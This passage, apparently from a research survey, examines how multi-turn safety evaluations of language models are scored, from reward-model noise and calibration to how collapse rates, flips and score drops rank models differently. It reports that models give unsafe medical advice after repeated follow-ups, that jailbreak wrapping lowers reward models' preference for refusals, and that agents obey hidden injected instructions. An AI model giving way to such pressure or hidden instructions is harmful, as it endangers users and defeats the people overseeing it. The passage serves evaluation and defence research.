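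They then tested reward models on 20 two-question conversations, and several did no better than random selection or did worse. Averaging three reward models didn't help there, although it had worked fairly well on single replies. The reward models were small (up to 7 billion parameters) and are now old, and 20 conversations is a small sample. But the models only had to rank replies to the same questions, which their training prepares them for and which is easier than comparing scores across turns.

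A more recent test examined a general-purpose language model following scoring instructions, so it is evidence about an LLM evaluator and not about a trained reward model. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, took 50 role-played dialogues of up to 20 turns and made eight versions of each with trivial edits, such as an extra space or one substituted word. The evaluator scored progress toward a speaker's goal from 0 to 10. In 78% of dialogues, the variance across the eight versions was between 0.2 and 0.6, which means a standard deviation of about 0.45 to 0.77. (The published percentages can't come from 50 dialogues, though they would fit 81.)

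The noise of 0.5 in the calculation above is therefore realistic for this evaluator. The researchers also scored eight different final replies to each dialogue, and in about two-thirds of dialogues the variance of the scores was no more than 0.6. So different replies often changed the score no more than a stray space or a substituted word might have. The researchers didn't score identical text repeatedly, so some of the variation may come from the evaluator's own randomness rather than the edits.

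Trained reward models are sensitive to wording too. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes that should not affect which of two replies is better. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from 83% to 68%. Some other changes hardly affected accuracy but shifted the raw scores a lot. This instability would not show up in an accuracy test, but could cause errors in a rule based on falling scores.

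Reward models can also become less accurate as the context grows. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a score. On questions about documents and on long reasoning tasks, most were accurate with less than 1,000 tokens of context, but all four fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. A ten-turn conversation with 300-word replies would reach that length.

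The result may not apply to conversations or to reward models that give only a score. Some errors occurred because models didn't follow the required output format, which is probably why one model scored 0% at the longest length, when guessing would have earned 50%. On the full benchmark, a larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the better reply in 51% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task.

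### Length, style and refusals

A reward model may also respond to the wrong features of a reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a preference for longer replies among the known limitations of Bradley-Terry models. If a model writes a full page at turn 1 and then correctly answers a simple follow-up in two sentences, its score may fall just because the second reply is shorter. Format matters too. When Wu and colleagues swapped the final-result formats of the right and wrong answers to math problems, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 95% to 73%.

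Refusals are a particular problem because a single score covers both safety and helpfulness. Suppose a user asks harmless questions for three turns and a dangerous one at turn 4. Refusing is correct, but a reward model that puts most weight on helpfulness may give the refusal a lower score than the earlier answers because it gives the user nothing. If the language model complied instead, the score might not fall at all.

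Wu and colleagues found that when a harmful request stood alone, the seven reward models that produce scores preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 82% to 93% of cases. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in text meant to make a model comply, the figure ranged from 32% to 97%, depending on the model and the wrapping. Earlier messages in an adversarial conversation may have a similar effect, so a reward model could stop penalizing unsafe help just when the tested model starts giving it. Before using score drops to find safety breaks, researchers should check that unsafe replies still get lower scores late in a conversation.

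### Scoring a reference reply in the same context

The most direct remedy for the unknown constant is to score a second reply to the same history and subtract:

a_t = r(x_t, y_t) - r(x_t, reference reply)

Both scores contain c(x_t), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(a_t) is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the actual reply to the reference, so an a_t of -1.5 means an 18% chance at any turn.

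Subtracting a reference score works only if the reference is about equally good at every turn. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the best 30% of replies across 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of 12 reference replies to each prompt. For all six reward models, the replies selected after the subtraction got lower human ratings, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better replies than others, and the subtraction removed that information along with the arbitrary constant.

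Their task was choosing training data, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the method finds breaks. But the same thing could happen in a conversation. If another language model writes the references and also gets worse as the history grows, the difference will stay flat while both decline. A safer reference is a reply that a person has checked at each turn. This takes more work, especially in adaptive tests, where nobody knows the history in advance.

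*TurnWise* (2026) uses a related design, comparing a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single-turn prompt. If the in-conversation replies have a win rate below 50%, the conversation made them worse. This separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task, but it requires an equivalent single-turn prompt.

A reference also adds noise. If the noise in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fall in a_t involves four scores instead of two, so its standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 1. The rule that flags falls of 1.5 would then falsely flag 6.7% of transitions instead of 1.7%. Averaging 12 references lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.1%.

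### Averaging, controls and calibration

Averaging several scores reduces random noise but not the constant c(x_t). Four independent scores per reply would cut the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 and almost eliminate false falls of 1.5 points. A reward model gives identical text the same score, so the scores would have to come from paraphrases or from different reward models. But paraphrases of a reply all share the same c(x_t), and different reward models may share a bias, since the 17 scorers all gave lower scores to longer prompts. Wu and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this reduced the accuracy lost to their edits from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on the unedited questions by four points.

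Harmless control conversations show how far scores fall when nothing has gone wrong. If the average score drops by 0.8 points by turn 8 in the controls and by 2 points in the test conversations, only 1.2 points need another explanation. The controls should match the test conversations in length and subject, since harder questions can lower scores too. *DistressBench*, for example, reports averages of 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones, but the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have stricter scoring, so the gap doesn't show that the conversations lowered the scores.

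Controls are also the best way to choose how large a fall counts as a break. Researchers can pick the smallest fall that flags, say, 5% of control conversations, without assuming independence, and should then check it on new controls. However, subtracting the controls' average removes only the typical effect of length, and each conversation's scores keep their own constant. The subtraction can also hide a real problem if the model's replies get worse in long harmless conversations, as the medical answers in Munnangi and Savage's study may have done.

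Calibration uses human labels to turn scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it whenever a reward model controls a safety decision, because a single Bradley-Terry score can't be read as a probability. But using one conversion for all turns would assume that a score of 2 means the same thing at turn 1 and turn 8. The conversion should depend on the turn number and history length, and researchers should test it separately on early and late turns.

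Calibration may also fail on new data. In *Poolwise*, thresholds that kept 30% of replies in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In a second dataset, the thresholds for five of the six reward models kept 46% to 60%. Calibrating individual turns also requires labels that people agree on, which the clinicians in *DistressBench* could not provide.

Developers could instead train the reward model to give each prompt's replies scores at the right average level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models on groups of four rated replies, with or without a term that pulls the average score for each prompt toward the average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the term selected replies rated 0.12 points higher across prompts, but it was slightly less accurate at ranking replies to the same prompt (75.3% compared with 76.1%). A developer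 who compared the two models only on ranking accuracy, the usual test, would therefore choose the one trained without the term, whose scores are harder to compare across prompts. Nobody has yet shown that training with the term makes scores comparable between the turns of one conversation.

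## Do different metrics rank models in the same order?

Someone choosing between two models may not care whether the failure rate is 40% or 50%, as long as the metric ranks the safer model first. Some metrics always give the same ranking as each other unless the two models' survival curves cross, while others can give different rankings even when the curves never touch.

### When metrics have to agree

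If model A's survival curve is at or above model B's at every turn, A ties or beats B on three of the usual summary metrics. The any-turn unsafe rate is one minus the last point on the curve, so A's can't be higher. The restricted mean survival time is the sum of the points on the curve, so A's can't be lower. The median break turn is the first turn at which the curve has fallen to one half, so A's can't be earlier.

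If two models' curves cross, their ranking can depend on how the curves are summarized. The curves could cross when one model has the early spike in risk that Bogdanov and colleagues describe and the other breaks mostly in the last few turns.

The guarantee doesn't cover the collapse rate or the mean break turn among broken conversations. Suppose we test two models on 100 conversations each, with a horizon of eight turns.

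| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that break at turn 1 | 10 | 60 | |
| Conversations that break later | 45, all at turn 2 | 16, all at turn 8 | |
| Any-turn unsafe rate | 55% | 76% | A |
| Median break turn | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean turns, capped at eight | 4.6 | 3.8 | A |
| Collapse rate | 50% | 40% | B |
| Mean break turn among broken conversations | 1.8 | 2.5 | B |

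More of A's conversations than B's are unbroken at every turn, but B looks better on the last two measures. The collapse rate leaves out conversations with an unsafe first reply, so it covers 90 of A's conversations and only 40 of B's. If B failed immediately on the hardest requests, its remaining 40 are also easier. The mean in the last row leaves out the conversations that never broke, 45 of A's and 24 of B's.

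When every first reply is either safe or unsafe, the collapse rate can be read off the survival curve:

collapse rate = 1 - S(H) / S(1)

where H is the horizon. Suppose a developer teaches a model to refuse more first requests, but the model still gives way later in all of those conversations. S(1) rises, S(H) stays the same, and the collapse rate gets worse, although no conversation breaks sooner than before.

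Li and colleagues' study of factual answers has the same difficulty, because each model's results cover only the questions that model answered correctly at first. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the conversations that both began well.

### Eight models in the same medical conversations

Jamil and Schmitt's medical test shows how much this matters with real models. It ran eight models through the same 500 three-turn scripts, producing 4,000 conversations in which each model saw its own earlier replies. A language model drafted the scripts, and two physicians reviewed every one before testing began.

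The judge, GPT-4o, labels each reply safe, leaky or unsafe. A leaky reply reveals relevant information about medication without recommending anything or making that information usable.

To check the judge, the two physicians separately labeled 400 of the conversations, 50 per model, without knowing which model had written the replies. They agreed on 92.2% of replies (kappa 0.86) and settled the rest together. The judge matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies. It was much less reliable on leaky replies, with an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.98 for safe replies and 0.95 for unsafe ones. It also missed some failures, since the physicians found unsafe replies in 282 conversations and the judge found them in 264.

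For the collapse rate, a leaky first reply doesn't count as safe, but only 31 conversations began with one. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,789 (61.4%) collapsed, seven in eight of them at turn 2.

| Model | Any-turn unsafe rate | Collapse rate | Safe first replies | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35.6% | 24.4% | 418 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |
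| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 417 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.8% | 48.5% | 398 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 396 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 80.8% | 70.9% | 327 | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.6% | 81.9% | 371 | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6% | 79.5% | 219 | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 96.2% | 369 | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

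Four of the 28 pairs of models switch order when ranked by collapse rate instead of by first replies, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.714. DeepSeek and Gemini both gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama, but both collapsed more often. The difference is largest for Gemini, which ranked sixth of eight on first replies, not far behind GPT-5.4. Of the 369 conversations it opened safely, 355 later collapsed, which a test with one question per conversation would have missed almost entirely.

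The any-turn and collapse rankings in the table are much closer, with only DeepSeek and Llama reversed, for a tau of 0.93. Jamil and Schmitt also publish how many conversations followed each sequence of labels, which is enough to calculate the survival curves. DeepSeek's survival rates after the three turns are 75%, 25% and 13%, and Llama's are 45%, 15% and 9%. DeepSeek is ahead at every turn but has the higher collapse rate, as in the invented example. Llama failed on more than half of the first replies, so its collapse rate covers only 219 conversations.

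### How certain is the order?

The researchers used a bootstrap to find out which differences might be due to chance. They recalculated the collapse rates on 5,000 random samples, each made by drawing 500 scenarios from the original 500 with repeats allowed. Of the 28 pairs of models, 26 kept their order in at least 95% of the samples. The two exceptions were GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and DeepSeek with Llama. DeepSeek's collapse rate was higher than Llama's in only about 80% of samples, so the one disagreement between the any-turn and collapse rankings could be partly due to chance.

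The judge's errors could also partly explain the disagreement. In the conversations that the physicians labeled, DeepSeek gave an unsafe reply in 46 of 50 and Llama in 42 of 50, so DeepSeek was worse on both measures. The judge had missed five of DeepSeek's 46 failures but only one of Llama's 42. Fifty conversations per model are too few to settle the order, but if the judge missed failures at similar rates in the other conversations, DeepSeek's any-turn rate would be higher than Llama's there too.

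Counting leaky replies as failures changes the rates but leaves both rankings the same. The pooled collapse rate rises from 61.4% to 70.7%. GPT-5.4's rate changes most, from 67.4% to 84.1%, which puts it almost level with GPT-5.4 Mini at 84.7%. The threshold sweep in *SaFeR-Steer* also left its ranking unchanged, but the main gap there was much larger.

How researchers collect the replies can matter more than either of these choices. Jamil and Schmitt had collected replies from seven of the models once before, using settings that differed between models, and they report how much each rate changed. Those changes imply that Grok's any-turn rate was 50.0% in the earlier collection and Claude Sonnet's was 47.2%, which put Sonnet ahead. In the final collection, Grok leads by more than 13 points. The bootstrap doesn't measure this uncertainty because it resamples only the scenarios.

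Ranking the models by their last reply gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the any-turn rate, although recovery makes a large difference to the rates. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (20%) had a safe third reply. Grok and Claude Sonnet recovered about 52% of the time and Llama only 4%.

Some of these recoveries also accomplish very little. In one published conversation, Claude Opus refused to name any antibiotics at turn 3 and pointed out that it had already listed them at turn 2.

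### More metrics on the same labels

The published label sequences make it possible to calculate several other metrics for the same conversations. For flips, a reply counts as either unsafe or not. For score drops, the labels can serve as a crude score, with safe as 2, leaky as 1 and unsafe as 0. A conversation then has a score drop if a later reply is two points below the first. Here is how the resulting rankings compare with the ranking by any-turn unsafe rate:

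| Metric | Pairs reversed, of 28 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate at the last turn | 0 | 1.00 |
| Collapse rate | 1 | 0.93 |
| Mean turns, capped at three | 2 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe rate at the first turn | 3 | 0.79 |
| Share of all conversations with a score drop | 5 | 0.64 |
| Number of flips | 7 | 0.50 |
| Mean break turn among broken conversations | 15 | -0.07 |

Every model has the same replies, labels and judge throughout, so all of these reversals come from the choice of metric. (Some involve differences too small to mean much.)

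The curves cross in both of the capped mean's reversals. Llama was safer than Gemini by the any-turn rate, 90.6% to 97.2%, but its conversations lasted an average of 1.6 turns, compared with 1.8 for Gemini. Neither is a good source of medical advice, but Gemini is the better choice for users who ask only once, and Llama is slightly better for those who keep asking. GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek swap places for the same reason.

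Llama also accounts for most of the reversals for flips and score drops. It has the fewest flips of any model, 226 in 500 conversations, just below Grok's 228. Grok's count is low largely because it stayed safe, but Llama was unsafe at all three turns in 255 conversations, so those conversations had no flips. Similarly, a model whose first reply is unsafe can't drop any further, which puts Llama third on score drops. The collapse rate divides the same score drops by the number of safe openings, which moves Llama from third to sixth.

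The mean break turn among broken conversations is essentially unrelated to how often the models fail. Grok failed least but has one of the earliest averages, 1.65, while DeepSeek has the latest, 1.85. In 12 of the 15 reversed pairs, the survival curves don't cross, so the model with the worse average was at least as good as the other at every turn.

The same thing happens in the gradual-escalation test by Wang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of full compliance of the six models, 13%, but also the earliest mean break turn among its failed runs. Ranking the models by that mean instead of by failure rate reverses seven of the 15 pairs, for a tau of 0.07. Including unbroken runs in the mean, capped at ten turns, reverses only one pair, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, whose failure rates differ by one percentage point.

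### Rankings in two other studies

The choice of threshold has a moderate effect in the same test. Counting partial as well as full compliance reverses two of the 15 pairs, for a tau of 0.73, because Gemini 3 Flash falls behind both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni. With about 200 runs per model, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of roughly four to five points. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash had full-compliance rates of 28% and 27%, so their order was already unclear. Gemini led Qwen3-Omni by seven points when only full compliance counted and trailed it by four when partial compliance was included, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

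Turn of Flip and Number of Flips rank models in almost the same order in the debate test by Hong and colleagues, who report both metrics for 11 models. None of the 55 pairs of models is reversed, although four are tied on at least one metric. This is the opposite of the result for flips in the medical conversations. The metrics agree here because few debates seem to have been lost from start to finish, so models with few flips had mostly held their assigned side.

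*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also applied several metrics to the same dialogues. It tested how long ten models could keep following a user's changing instructions, such as limits on format or content. Each dialogue continued until the model had failed three turns in a row. Dialogue length and the average share of turns with every instruction followed rank the models in the same order. Ranking by the longest run of successful turns reverses two of the 45 pairs of models from that order, and ranking by how often the model succeeded right after a failure reverses five.

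The rankings agree closely, partly because of the stopping rule. A model that recovers more often avoids three failures in a row, so its dialogues last longer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were also far ahead of the rest, and different metrics usually rank models in the same order when the gaps between them are large.

In *DistressBench*, the ranking of models depends on which turns are counted. The benchmark normally gives a model credit only for what it does in its final reply. Giving credit for what it did at any turn raised the share of requirements met by 13.5 percentage points, and some models gained more than others. Clinicians agreed less with the any-turn scores (kappa 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the final-reply scores), but they had been told to grade the final reply, so this doesn't show which rule is better.

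### The same metric on different tests

Changing the conversations can reorder models more than changing the metric. Hong and colleagues used Turn of Flip in all three of their scenarios, and the order was quite different in each:

| Scenarios compared | Pairs reversed, of 55 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Debates and false assumptions | 12 | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes and false assumptions | 16 | 0.40 |
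| Debates and stereotypes | 17 | 0.36 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large model, ranked second in debates but seventh on stereotypes. Gemma-2-9b-it, a small model from Google, went from ninth to third. The formula is the same in each scenario, but it measures slightly different behavior, since a model can score zero on a stereotype just by overlooking it in the first reply. The judge was also less reliable outside debates, which may account for some of the reversals.

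Wang and colleagues changed only how the simulated user behaved, keeping the forbidden goals, judge and threshold the same. Full-compliance rankings under gradual escalation and immediate pressure disagree on the order of five of the 15 pairs of models, for a tau of 0.33. Qwen2.5-Omni had the second-lowest failure rate under gradual escalation (20%) and the highest under immediate pressure (72%), a change far too large to be chance. In this study, changing the user's behavior affected the ranking more than counting any compliance instead of only full compliance.

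Even within one medical test, Jamil and Schmitt found that the share of conversations that began safely but had an unsafe reply at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the type of follow-up question. A benchmark with a different mix of follow-ups would produce different survival curves, and it could rank models differently if they are sensitive to different questions.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared models' scores on single requests and in conversations. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.732. GLM-4-32B was sixth on single requests and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two parts of the test are organized around different kinds of problems, so longer conversations are only one possible reason for the changes.

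### Disagreement between whole benchmarks

Two published benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scoring methods, so a disagreement between them is hard to explain. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of prompts and scoring methods using five benchmarks of harmful requests. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and the study scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method. The prompts were single requests, so the study measures harmful replies in general rather than breaks during a conversation.

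Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.155 for scoring methods and 0.099 for prompts. But the scoring method had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the evidence suggestive. A scoring method includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The rankings exclude one method because it marked nearly every answer as unsafe.

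The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks, while those in the middle moved much more. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest, and two models that had been modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The ranks of seven models with middling averages varied with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.8 for the six most stable models. One model tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

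Some of this is expected in any ranking. A model in last place can only move up, and models in the middle often have similar scores, so a small change can move one past several others. Zhang's changes to the wording of a judge's instructions also mainly reversed the order of models with similar rates. Some of the movement between prompt sets may also be chance, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected only one answer per prompt. These explanations don't make the middle ranks more useful for choosing between two models there.

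Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The rankings from different benchmarks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy, even though all five benchmarks based their categories on AI companies' usage policies. Many of the disputed privacy answers explained how something harmful works without giving instructions, and the scoring methods treated such answers differently.

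The most extreme disagreement is among tests of AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks for its user. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target. The researchers measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the rankings showed no sign of agreement.

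Some of these reversals are too large to be sampling error. GPT-5.4 failed 4% of the time on AgentHarm and 100% on AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 failed 74% of the time on AgentHarm and 40% on AgentDojo. The two models' confidence intervals are far apart on both tests. Both rankings could be correct, because a model can reliably refuse harmful requests from its user and still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction.

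But the overall figure of 0.10 is less informative than it looks. It covers the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those never failed on InjecAgent. The other, Grok, failed once in 50 cases. InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, so its ranking couldn't have matched the others. On AgentHarm, most models had failure rates between 4% and 20%, again from only 50 cases each, so much of that order could be chance. More puzzlingly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure resistance to hidden instructions, but neither result can be a good estimate of that in general.

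### All three kinds of metric on one set of conversations

Few studies apply first-unsafe-turn, flip and score-drop metrics to the same conversations. Jamil and Schmitt's data allow only a rough comparison, because a three-turn conversation can contain at most two flips and three labels are too few to show a slow decline. Hong and colleagues use longer conversations and two flip metrics, but their judge gives no graded safety score.

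A better test would score every reply on a fine-grained scale and let conversations continue after the first failure, so that researchers could calculate all three kinds of metric afterward. They could resample the conversations to see which reversals might be chance, and use human labels to see which come from the judge. They would also need to repeat the test with a different set of conversations, because a ranking that stays the same under every metric may still change when the user asks about something else.
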